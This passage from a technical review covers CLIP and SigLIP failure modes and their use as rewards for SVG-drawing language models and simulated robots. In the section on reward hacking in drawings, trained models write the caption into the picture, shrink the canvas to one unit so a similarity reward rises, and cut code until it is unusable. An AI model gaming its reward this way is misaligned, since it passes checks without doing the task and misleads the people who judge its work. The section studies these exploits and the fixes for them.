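| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The standard errors are about 0.03 for ambiguous words and 0.02 for compound nouns, so the full name clearly helps with both. Templates make no reliable difference. A second name probably helps because it can show which meaning is intended.

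Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors handled ambiguous words and compound nouns much better than text prompts did. The image vectors therefore contain distinctions that the prompts don't pick out. The text encoder isn't always the cause, because some prompts are ambiguous even to a person, such as "a crane", which could mean the bird or the machine.

Dreyer and colleagues searched specifically for failures, so the number of cases is not an error rate. They also found these failures using one fairly small CLIP model, which may partly explain why larger models did better on the same pictures.

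### Names outweigh descriptions

In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP classified pictures far less accurately from a description alone than from a class name alone. Averaged over three datasets and three versions of the model, it classified 78.2% of pictures correctly with the class name and 24.3% with a description written by a language model, such as "a red beak and striped wings". On a collection of pet photographs, accuracy was 88% with the name and 15% with the description.

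In another test, names were paired with both fitting and unfitting descriptions, and an answer counted as correct only if CLIP chose the right name together with a description belonging to it. Accuracy was 2.3%. The test is harsh because the language model described the class rather than the individual photograph, so a correct description may mention something the photograph doesn't show, and a description of one breed of dog may suit several others. Those problems also affect prompts that contain only a description.

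Xue and colleagues appear to report cosines multiplied by 100, so their figures are divided by 100 here. Replacing the right name with a wrong one lowered the score by 0.059 on average over six datasets. Replacing a fitting description with an unfitting one, while keeping the right name, lowered it by only 0.0023. For aircraft the difference was 0.0002, and for flowers the unfitting descriptions scored slightly higher.

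Similar text vectors may explain the small gap in scores. If "a bird with a red beak" and "a bird with blue wheels" have nearly the same text vector, any picture will get similar scores for both. But the gap can also be small when the text vectors are far apart, if the image vector reflects too little of the detail, and the study does not report the distances between its prompts. In either case, a system rewarded for drawing "a bird with a red beak" would probably gain much more from making the bird recognisable than from colouring its beak.

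### What a language model learns to write

One can also turn the problem around and ask which texts score highest for a given set of pictures. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to describe types of birds, dogs, flowers, cars and other things. The reward for a description $d$ was its average cosine with the pictures in the set $D_c$, which all show the concept:

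$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\tau\cos(u_x,v_d)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant scale. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and subtracting it keeps the text readable.

They ran 42 experiments with seven contrastive models and six datasets. In 33 of them, the new descriptions classified pictures better than a standard set of 80 templates. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions into informative ones and uninformative ones, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the concept's name. On a sample, it agreed with the researchers' judgement 86% of the time.

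In 10 of the 33 successful experiments, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. In another 16, the uninformative descriptions improved accuracy considerably on their own. Many of the informative descriptions gave non-visual facts, such as the continent where a bird lives.

Training on SigLIP's scores produced the oddest text. When asked to describe a Chihuahua, the language model gave facts about the breed at the start of training, but by the end it was writing about "my Chihuahua dog Huey who passed away". When trained on CLIP's scores, it kept to facts about the breed.

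The reward includes no pictures of other concepts, so a phrase that suits all photographs raises it as reliably as an accurate detail does. This increases the prompt offset, but it can't explain the better classification, because adding the same amount to every class's score would leave the ranking unchanged. Phrases typical of web pages may bring a prompt closer to the captions in the training data, which would fit the theory that the score reflects how people caption pictures. Adding "Click to enlarge." to a plain prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%, but slightly lowered CLIP's.

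In most of the experiments with birds and flowers, weakening the KL penalty, which allows stronger optimisation of the score, made the descriptions even less informative. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, so the general pattern matters more than the exact phrases.

### Is an ideal CLIP impossible?

Kang and colleagues argue that, even with better training, some failures are unavoidable for any model that represents each picture and each text by one unit vector and compares them by cosine. Their proof uses a small, simplified world with no more concepts than the vectors have dimensions. No concept is a subclass of another, and each has one representative picture and one text. The encoders can place every picture and text wherever is best. They reason that if a contradiction arises in this simplified world, it must also arise in the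 real one.

An ideal model has to meet four conditions:

- **Content:** a picture of a car and a ball scores higher for "a car" than for something absent, and pictures of the same object lie closer together than pictures of different objects.
- **Attribute binding:** a red car with a black ball has a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
- **Location:** moving an object changes the vector, and pictures that share a location or spatial relation lie closer together.
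- **Negation:** "not a chair" lies far from "a chair", and "not a chair" and "not a penguin" lie closer together than "a chair" and "a penguin", since many pictures fit both negations.

According to the abstract, no model can meet any two of these conditions together, but the proofs cover only the pairs that include the first.

For attribute binding, the argument starts from the best position for a picture of two objects. Kang and colleagues define this as the position that maximises its cosines with the two objects' own vectors and minimises those with all other objects. On the assumption that the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length one. An attribute then shifts an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's text vector. If "red" and "black" suit cars and balls equally well, the vector of a red car with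 a black ball is proportional to

$$(1-\delta)(u_{\text{car}}+u_{\text{ball}})+p\,v_{\text{red}}+q\,v_{\text{black}}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are constants. Swapping the colours gives exactly the same sum, so the two pictures have the same vector.

This describes the kind of error behind the purple lemon, but it doesn't prove that the error is unavoidable. The content condition only requires some cosines to be larger than others, which many positions satisfy. The exact sum comes from also requiring the position to be "best". The binding condition only requires the cosine between the two pictures to be below 1, and the encoders already meet it because the paper defines them as never giving two pictures the same vector.

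A small construction shows that there is room for binding. Let $g$ be the unit vector that the proof assigns to both pictures, and let $h$ be a unit vector for what their two captions have in common. Choose a unit vector $w$ at right angles to $g$, $h$ and the vectors of all single objects. Then set

$$u_{\pm}=\frac{g\pm\varepsilon w}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},\qquad v_{\pm}=\frac{h\pm\varepsilon w}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

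with plus for the red car and black ball, and minus for the colours swapped. Adding $w$ multiplies a picture's cosines with all single-object prompts by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But each picture now scores higher for its own caption, by $2\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the difference is 0.02, enough for an 88% share at CLIP's scale. A vector with a few hundred dimensions may not have room for every combination of objects and attributes, but that would be a limit on capacity, which the proof does not address.

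Kang and colleagues also add random noise to the vectors, and the cosine between the two pictures stays at about 1. This still satisfies a condition that the cosine be less than 1, and random noise is a poor substitute for a component trained to encode binding.

The argument about negation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the best vector for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "a chair". Two negations then have the same cosine as the concepts they negate, although they should be closer. Suppose instead that each negation is 0.8 times the opposite vector plus 0.6 times a direction shared by all negations. With 101 evenly spaced concepts, any two concepts have a cosine of −0.01, while any two negations have a cosine of 0.35. "Not a chair" still has a cosine of −0.8 with "a chair", so the negation condition holds.

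The proof about location assumes that captions that don't fit a picture push its vector in the opposite direction. If those captions have no effect, the contradiction disappears. The proofs therefore show that adding up concept vectors cannot represent binding and that some ways of encoding location and negation fail, but not that every shared cosine space must fail. The earlier finding that linear classifiers can often recover which object has which attribute from CLIP's image vectors suggests that real CLIP does more than add up concepts.

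### Comparing every word with every patch

The remedy Kang and colleagues propose does not depend on their proof. They keep CLIP's encoders but use the vectors for all the words and patches, instead of one vector for the whole text and one for the whole picture. The cosines between the text and image vectors form a table with up to 30 rows for pieces of text and 197 columns for the patches and class token. Because the columns follow the patches' positions, the table preserves the location of things in the picture.

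CLIP's vectors for words like "above" and "not" were of little use, so the researchers replaced each of these rows with a fixed random pattern that labels the word. A small convolutional network then computed the score from the table. They trained it on about 20,000 examples that included deliberately similar wrong pairs. The table below gives accuracies in per cent for the version trained on COCO photographs and for the CLIP model it builds on.

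| Test | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP | Word-by-patch network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding, CLEVR-bind | 25.0 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 39.9 |
| Spatial relations, WhatsUp | 25.0 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 63.7 |
| Spatial relations, COCO | 50.0 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 72.4 |
| Negation, NegBench on COCO | 25.0 | 41.5 | 26.3 | 48.6 |

The gains are largest for spatial relations. Attribute binding remains poor on this test, and negation improves only moderately.

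Kang and colleagues also trained a scoring network on CLIP's usual pair of single vectors. It reached only 25.4% on WhatsUp, which they take as support for their claim that a single vector is the problem. But a small transformer given the full tables reached only 29.4%, so a network's failure to learn from so little data does not show that its input lacks the information.

Most of these tests use short captions built from templates. To handle more natural sentences, Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simplify the text and identify words such as "near". On captions with two objects swapped, accuracy rose from 60.2% with CLIP to 63.8%; guessing would give 50%.

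The method also weakens CLIP's ability to recognise objects by name. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.2% on Caltech101, a collection of varied everyday objects, and from 67.7% to 43.7% on Flowers102, where the model has to tell similar species apart.

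## Rewarding programs that draw

When a similarity score is used as a reward, the system being trained makes new pictures to raise that score, so any weakness in the score can affect what the system learns. Language models that draw by writing code are a direct test of this, because everything they draw consists of simple shapes and lines. Two research groups trained such models in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions about whether contrastive rewards work.

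### From caption to update

Both groups used SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours. For example, the line `<circle cx="80" cy="20" r="10" fill="gold"/>` draws a yellow disc near the top right of a 100-by-100 canvas.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each training step starts with 128 captions. For each caption, the model writes several programs, each preceded by a plan in words. A renderer turns the code into pixels, and CLIP or SigLIP scores the picture against the caption. A program that lacks the required layout gets a reward of zero, like one that fails to render. With $R_i$ for the reward of program $i$, GRPO gives the program an advantage over the others for the same caption:

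$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The model's only feedback on each drawing is a single number for the whole program. It never receives the image itself. If a motorcycle has good wheels and misplaced handlebars, the code for both gets the same credit.

This method needs captions but no example programs. Chen and colleagues used about 95,000 captions, half from COCO photographs and half from a collection of vector illustrations.

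### CLIPDraw and its gradients

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2022), an earlier method, uses no language model. It starts with 256 random curves on a white canvas and adjusts their positions, thickness and colours over 250 steps to raise the drawing's cosine similarity with a prompt. The renderer and CLIP's image encoder are both differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to each curve would affect the score.

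At each step, CLIPDraw scores eight copies of the drawing, each with a random crop and change of perspective. Frans and colleagues also ran the method without these distortions. The table gives the average cosine of the finished drawings over 64 distorted copies.

| Prompt | Optimised with distortions | Optimised without |
|---|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| A painting of a sunset | 0.390 | 0.325 |
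| Sheep wearing a top hat | 0.434 | 0.215 |
| A watercolour of a fire truck | 0.507 | 0.233 |

Drawings optimised without distortions reached high scores during optimisation but looked like nonsense to people, and their scores fell when copies of them were distorted. Drawings optimised with distortions were recognisable and scored well above 0.28, the score of an ordinary good match. Flat strokes of colour therefore don't prevent a high score, even for a prompt that names no medium, such as the sheep prompt.

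A picture can score very highly without being a good likeness. CLIPDraw often wrote words from the prompt into the picture. For "fast food" it drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers, which covers two meanings of "fast". Frans and colleagues could reduce the writing by penalising similarity to "words and text", but many such negative prompts had little effect. None of those they tried, including "a low-quality drawing", reliably improved quality.

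It is probably harder for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring nonsense, because it gets no information about how each shape should change and has to build the picture from code it can already write.

### Two opposite findings

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mainly trained models to convert images into SVG, but they also trained Qwen3-8B to draw from captions. They report that rewards based on CLIP were "not effective" for this, because the drawings are far outside the distribution of natural images on which CLIP was trained. Instead, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, as a judge. They asked it yes-or-no questions, including whether the drawing resembled the description and, more strictly, whether it matched clearly, accurately and attractively.

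They say this reward gave a much stronger training signal and agreed better with human preferences, but they give no results for a model trained with CLIP rewards, so it is unclear whether CLIP failed completely or only helped less.

Their results do show that training with a judge helped. After training on captions from Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, the average rating for matching such captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. The average CLIP cosine rose only from 0.225 to 0.244. However, the ratings came from a larger model in the same family as the judge, so the two may share biases. The paper is also unclear about the reward. One passage describes it as coming only from the 7-billion-parameter judge, but another describes a final mix that included a 72-billion-parameter evaluator, the same size as the model that gave the ratings.

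Chen and colleagues trained with contrastive rewards and compared four encoders. They measured the result with a VQA score, the share of questions about the requested content that a separate vision-language model answers correctly from the drawing. The scene captions come from COCO, and the object captions mostly describe single objects.

| Reward encoder | Scenes | Objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
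| None, before training | 0.265 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.545 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.571 |
| SigLIP Base | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.596 |
| SigLIP Large | 0.628 | 0.549 | 0.589 |

All four rewards improved the drawings considerably. The model trained with SigLIP Base scored 0.584, slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. But the trained model was not better at drawing overall, because it averaged 60.8 out of 100 on prompts that test attributes, spatial relations and counting, while Claude averaged 84.8.

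A VQA score also comes from a vision-language model, which might share the reward's weaknesses, so Chen and colleagues added a test that uses no such model. The prompts ask for two coloured shapes in a given relation, such as a purple square to the left of a blue circle, and a program checks the coordinates in the code.

| Requested relation | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
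| Left of | 63% | 100% |
| Right of | 63% | 100% |
| Above | 9% | 55% |
| Below | 23% | 85% |
| Overlapping | 90% | 79% |
| Not overlapping | 0% | 14% |
| All | 41% | 72% |

This is good evidence that the gains go beyond higher encoder scores. But the model still usually failed to keep two shapes apart, and it became somewhat worse at making them overlap. A similar model with ordinary instruction training but no training on drawings passed 59%, so part of the gain may come from following instructions better rather than from learning to draw.

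The improvement in spatial relations and colours is surprising, since contrastive models are poor at telling which attribute belongs to which object. On prompts about coloured objects, the average grade rose from 7.1 to 84.3. A drawing with a colour on the wrong object could get at most 50 from the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at least 69% of the drawings must have been fully correct. The language model may already have been able to match colours to objects, since the caption states each pairing and the code sets each shape's colour separately. If so, the reward only had to train it to draw recognisable objects. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

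### Why the results might differ

CLIP's unfamiliarity with drawings is not a convincing explanation by itself, because web training data contains millions of drawings and a penalty on all vector graphics would largely cancel out within a group.

Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on converting images into SVG also suggest that CLIP's image encoder can distinguish good drawings from bad ones. One experiment used only DreamSim as the reward, which compares two pictures using features from two CLIP-type encoders and the vision-only encoder DINOv2. Training with it improved the score on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where lower is better, from 17.44 to 11.30, close to the 10.90 from a reward that compared pixels. But this task compares a drawing with another picture, so it doesn't require matching drawings with text.

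Matching with text may also be of some use. Rodriguez and colleagues report average CLIP scores and judge ratings on icon captions for ten models without their reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two is 0.81, or 0.56 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which leads on both. So CLIP scores partly reflect which models draw better. A reward has to distinguish between drawings by the same model, which is harder.

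Chen and colleagues started with a base model that was much worse at drawing. Its average CLIP cosine on scenes was 0.155, while Rodriguez and colleagues' base model, Qwen3-8B, started at 0.225 on similar captions. Measurement differences probably don't explain the whole 0.07 gap, because three commercial models that both groups tested scored only 0.005 to 0.03 higher in Rodriguez and colleagues' results.

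A coarse reward may be enough to turn unrecognisable shapes into passable drawings but not to improve drawings that are already decent. Chen and colleagues' training record fits this idea. The average grade on attributes, relations and counting rose from 7.4 at step 30 to 56.7 at step 270, then mostly fluctuated between 52 and 61 until step 780. However, a similar plateau might occur with any reward, and nobody has trained Qwen3-8B with both a coarse reward and a finer one.

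Model size alone does not explain the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found reinforcement learning ineffective with a 3-billion-parameter model, which they thought lacked basic skill with SVG. Chen and colleagues trained a different model of the same size with a contrastive reward and reached a VQA score of 0.559.

Chen and colleagues also trained on each half of their captions separately. Captions of photographs alone gave an average VQA score of 0.597, and captions of vector graphics alone gave 0.502. Both are far above the original 0.325, so a contrastive reward can work with either kind of caption. Each model did best on the kind of caption it had trained on.

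Even CLIP ViT-B/32, the weakest encoder in the comparison, produced a gain about four-fifths as large as the one from SigLIP Base, so the choice of encoder could explain a smaller improvement but not the absence of one.

SigLIP outperforms CLIP only on scenes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more varied training data, but resolution could also explain it. The SigLIP models divide a 384-pixel picture into 576 patches, while the standard versions of the two CLIP models use 49 and 256. Finer patches should help more with scenes that contain several small objects than with a single large object. Testing this would require comparing the same encoder at different resolutions.

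**Measures of success.** The two groups may also have meant different things by "effective". Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether the requested content was there, while Rodriguez and colleagues also asked for an attractive picture in one of their judge prompts. A reward could make a motorcycle recognisable without making it attractive. One of the rewards Rodriguez and colleagues rejected, CLIP Aesthetics, rates appearance and so gives little guidance about whether the picture matches the caption.

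### Centring and dividing

As printed, the two update rules differ as well. Rodriguez and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = R_i-\text{mean}(R)$$

The effect depends on how much the rewards vary within a group. The following groups of four drawings are invented. The contrastive rewards use Chen and colleagues' rescaling, so the four valid drawings have cosines between 0.256 and 0.280.

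| Group | Rewards | Centred | Centred and divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, all valid | 0.640, 0.636, 0.632, 0.628 | +0.006, +0.002, −0.002, −0.006 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Contrastive, one failure | 0.640, 0.636, 0.632, 0 | +0.163, +0.159, +0.155, −0.477 | +0.59, +0.58, +0.56, −1.73 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

With centring alone, the largest advantage in the group with a failure is about 80 times the largest in the group of valid drawings. The model being trained would therefore learn mainly to avoid failures, and little about which valid drawing is better. Division nearly removes this imbalance. A judge's yes or no produces large differences with or without division, so it could look like a much stronger signal than CLIP.

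Small advantages do not necessarily slow learning. Both teams used the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients, so shrinking every reward by the same factor would change little. The difference between the rules matters when rewards vary much more within some groups than others, or when a small CLIP term is added to larger rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise as well as real differences. If four drawings are equally good and their scores differ only because of irrelevant details, the division still gives one of them a large positive advantage and another a large negative one.

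This explanation is an untested inference from the printed formulas. Both groups built on existing software (EasyR1 and VERL for one, oat-zero for the other), and their code may not follow the formulas exactly. Training the same model with the same CLIP reward under both rules would show whether division matters.

### Reward hacking in drawings

Rodriguez and colleagues saw models raise their reward by writing the caption into the picture, especially with CLIP-based rewards. In response, they began removing text elements before rendering and added a vision-language judge to make the reward more robust. Their verdict on CLIP may partly reflect models that learned to write the caption instead of drawing what it describes, but they do not say whether the CLIP runs came before or after they began removing text.

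Chen and colleagues give a reward of zero to any program that contains one of SVG's three text tags. This is stricter than removing the text, which takes away the benefit of writing without penalising it. They also left text-centred items out of the training data. Neither rule prevents a model from building letters out of lines, as CLIPDraw did with its curves.

Other exploits don't depend on CLIP. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to copy images, each program set the size of its own canvas. Some models set it to one unit by one unit. The renderer then shrank both the drawing and the original so much that they looked alike, and the reward was high. Rendering every drawing at the original's size fixed the problem.

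A reward for short code caused a different failure. With $L$ for the length of the program and $L^{*}$ for that of the reference program, the reward was

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\,L-L^{*}/2)}{L^{*}}\right)^2$$

The length reward is 0.75 for a program as long as the reference and 1 for a program half as long. The paper describes half the length as a peak, but by this formula every shorter program also gets 1, so the reward doesn't penalise further shrinking. In some runs, programs shrank until their output became unusable. The researchers solved this by giving the length reward a low weight at first and raising it later in training.

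Chen and colleagues estimated that a model from early in training would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per caption to match the best scores of later versions. This estimate, extrapolated from far fewer attempts, shows that training raised the score more than repeated sampling practically could. But the score came from SigLIP, which also supplied the reward, so it cannot show where the reward was wrong. The check on coordinates is better evidence that the drawings themselves improved.

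### Colours and unrequested details

The choice of encoder also affects style. Chen and colleagues noticed that models trained with CLIP tended to use basic colour names such as "red" and "blue" in their code, while those trained with SigLIP more often used muted colours written as hex codes, such as the near-grey #948E8F. They suggest that SigLIP encourages finer colour matching.

The evidence for this is thin, because the paper shows only a few examples and does not measure saturation. For a caption about a blue train beside a mountain, the CLIP excerpt shows a small royal-blue rectangle and the SigLIP excerpt shows a grey-green polygon with a jagged outline, which looks like the mountain, so the two colours may belong to different objects. The paper does measure how much drawings for the same caption differed from one another, with higher scores meaning more variety. The averages were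 0.134 and 0.157 for the CLIP models, and 0.189 and 0.203 for the SigLIP models. These scores support the claim of greater variety, but not specifically of colour.

Drawings also became more elaborate during training. The model divided objects into more parts and added things that the caption did not mention, such as sprinkles on a cake or a surfer in a beach scene. It labelled a growing share of its code comments "optional". Chen and colleagues see these additions as plausible details that make a scene more complete.

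Such details may raise the score because web photographs usually show more than their captions mention, so a picture with the usual surroundings may match a caption better than one with only the named objects. That helps if the user wants a typical beach, but the program could also add people to a beach that the user wants empty. Chen and colleagues did not test such prompts.

Rewarding a program for a higher CLIP score can also make its drawings less like people's. One student coursework project took a model that imitates people's owl doodles and rewarded it according to CLIP's confidence that a finished sketch showed an owl rather than one of four other animals. Average confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.59, but the sketches became less varied and less like the human ones. They remained recognisable, with a separate classifier identifying 99.1% of them as owls, up from 97.7%. A project this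 small can illustrate the trade-off but can't show how common it is.

### Follow-up work

Later projects have kept CLIP but changed its role. *Reason-SVG* (2025, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026) first trains a model on worked examples and then applies reinforcement learning. CLIP measures how well the drawing matches the prompt, while other parts of the reward cover appearance, valid code and the written plan. The update divides by the group's standard deviation, as in Chen and colleagues' formula, but this rescales only the combined reward. If the CLIP term varies much less than the others, the division cannot restore its influence, so the weights given to the separate terms matter.

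*SVG-Score* (2026) addresses the possible mismatch between CLIP and vector graphics. It continues the contrastive training of three CLIP models on SVG drawings, then fine-tunes them on people's preferences between pairs of drawings. It also trains a separate judge to predict human ratings from 1 to 5. The judge receives a reward of 1 for an exact prediction, 0.6 if it is off by one and −0.8 if it is off by four. A further term rewards it for correctly ranking drawings of the same caption, which is the comparison needed to reward a drawing model.

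## Rewarding agents in simulated and real scenes

A drawing program gets one score for each finished picture, whereas a contrastive model can score a robot or game character's camera image after every step. Training then favours any behaviour that leads to high-scoring images, even if it never completes the task.

### From camera frame to reward

The user states the goal in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", which serves as the prompt. After every action, a renderer turns the new state of the simulated world into a picture, and the picture's similarity score becomes the reward for that step. With $x_t$ for the picture at step $t$ and $p$ for the prompt, reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

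$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\cos(u_{x_t},v_p)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The agent itself may never receive the picture. It can act on joint angles and positions while the picture goes only to the encoder.

The encoder scores each frame separately, so the goal has to be recognisable in a still image. Kneeling can be recognised this way, but walking backwards is hard to distinguish from walking forwards.

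Simulated scenes also differ from typical depictions of their subjects. A physics simulator may show limbs as smooth capsules on a bare floor, and a simple game may show a car as a few black shapes. Web training data includes many drawings, but people rarely post frames like these with a caption about what the figure is doing.

If an image style lowers every frame's score equally, it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward in episodes of fixed length, just as it doesn't change the ranking of drawings for one caption. The style does harm if the encoder can no longer tell a kneeling figure from a crouching one. A constant shift also matters when episodes can end early, because an agent that gets a positive score at every step can earn more by prolonging the episode, whatever the picture shows.

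### Balancing poles and kneeling robots

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that CLIP's cosine similarity alone can be enough to teach an agent a task. They began with two standard exercises, CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. CartPole normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach an agent to balance it. They removed this rule so that the agent had to learn from CLIP's scores.

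In CartPole, the score peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, it peaked at roughly the right place, but rose so unevenly towards it that no agent learned the task. With realistic textures on the car and mountain, and a correction that uses a second prompt, the score followed the slope of the hill. With most strengths of the correction, agents solved both CartPole and the textured MountainCar every time.

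Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rewards are useful only when a scene is photorealistic enough for the encoder. The experiment also allows the weaker conclusion that the objects named in the prompt must be recognisable. The prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the textures made the mountain look like a mountain. A clear drawing of one might have helped as well.

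Their main experiment used a humanoid robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained it on eight poses, each from a one-sentence prompt, for 10 million steps per run.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose, all by the version of the agent that had the highest CLIP reward among four training runs. The success rates therefore describe the best run, not a typical one.

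Appearance also affected the success rate for kneeling, which was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The new colours must have helped the encoder to distinguish poses. All frames within a run had the same colours, so a constant penalty on the original style can't explain the lower rate.

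Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to known weaknesses of CLIP, such as poor spatial reasoning. They suspect it can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The prompt for raised arms also begins "a humanoid robot standing up", and that pose succeeded every time, so similar wording is not the whole explanation. Raised arms change the robot's outline much more than crossed arms do. The failure to stand on one leg may have nothing to do with CLIP, since the robot's feet are round and the pose may be physically impossible.

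Encoder size made the largest difference. Only the largest public CLIP model of the time, ViT-bigG-14, taught the robot to kneel, with a success rate of 100%. Three smaller models all had a rate of 0%. Yet the rewards themselves improved gradually with size. The researchers measured this with the EPIC distance, which for goals of this kind reduces to

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and a person's yes-or-no label for each frame. It is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.71 for none.

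The jump may be sudden partly because a correlation summarises all the labelled frames, whereas an agent looks for the highest-scoring frame it can reach. One wrong pose that outscores kneeling is enough to ruin training, even if the scores are right for nearly all other frames. The labelled frames also came from training with the largest encoder, so they may not include the wrong poses that agents found with the smaller ones.

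### Adding a baseline prompt

The correction, called goal-baseline regularisation, uses a second prompt for the neutral scene, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $g$ be the unit vector of the goal prompt, $b$ that of the baseline prompt and $s$ that of the frame. With $L$ for the straight line through $b$ and $g$, the reward is

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L s+(1-\alpha)s-g\right\rVert^2$$

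where $\text{proj}_L s$ is the point on the line closest to $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the ordinary cosine. At $\alpha=1$ only the frame's position along the line counts.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Take $g=(0.96,\,0.28)$ and $b=(0.96,\,-0.28)$. The prompts agree in the first coordinate, which stands for the presence of a robot, and differ in the second, which stands for kneeling. For a frame $s=(x,y)$, the closest point on the line is $(0.96,\,y)$, and the reward becomes

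$$R=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\alpha)^2(x-0.96)^2+(y-0.28)^2\right]$$

So $\alpha$ reduces the influence of what the prompts share and leaves their difference at full weight. The frames below are invented.

| Frame | Vector | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot standing in clear view | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Robot kneeling, partly hidden | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
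| No robot | (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The ordinary cosine scores the standing robot higher than the kneeling one because the standing robot is easier to see. At $\alpha=0.5$ the kneeling robot scores higher. At $\alpha=1$ the frame without a robot gets the highest possible reward, because the formula no longer depends on whether a robot is there.

Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than either extreme. For kneeling, the correction brought the scores closer to the human labels, especially with smaller encoders. It didn't fix the problems with the three difficult poses, and larger values of $\alpha$ made the results worse.

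### Training the judge on the game

One can train the encoder on the simulator's own images instead of making the simulator look more like a photograph. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks. They trained a contrastive model called MineCLIP on 640,000 YouTube clips, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. The model starts from OpenAI's CLIP and scores the latest 16 frames together, so it can also respond to movement.

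Agents were trained with different rewards on eight tasks in which Minecraft can check success, such as milking a cow or fighting a zombie. The average success rates, calculated from the published results, were 37% with MineCLIP, 45% with rewards hand-written for each task, and 7% with a reward for success alone. With the original CLIP, no agent succeeded at any task. For fighting a spider, the reward for success alone gave 48%, so CLIP's scores were worse there than no guidance.

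Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones for CLIP. Comparing CLIP with MineCLIP doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, though, because MineCLIP also receives several frames at once and the original CLIP was not built for video. MineCLIP's average also combines very different results. It beat the handwritten reward on hunting cows (84% to 48%) but lost to it on shearing sheep (12% to 52%).

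A test of the models as graders supports the explanation based on appearance. People collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four further tasks, and the models had to tell the two apart. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of successes a model finds with the share of its reported successes that are correct.

| Task | MineCLIP | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 98.4 |
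| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 80.6 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4 | 54.1 |
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 48.7 |

Calling every attempt a success would score 66.7. CLIP scores higher than that for oceans and holes, which look similar in the game and in reality, and lower for carpets and for the portal, which exists only in the game.

However, grading finished attempts is easier than guiding an agent. CLIP achieved an F1 score of 80.6 when grading attempts to dig a hole, but no agent trained with its reward learned to dig one. Success in that experiment was measured with MineCLIP, which favours the agents trained with MineCLIP's reward. A large error is less likely, though, because MineCLIP agreed almost perfectly with people on the test attempts.

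### Near the window, not touching the handle

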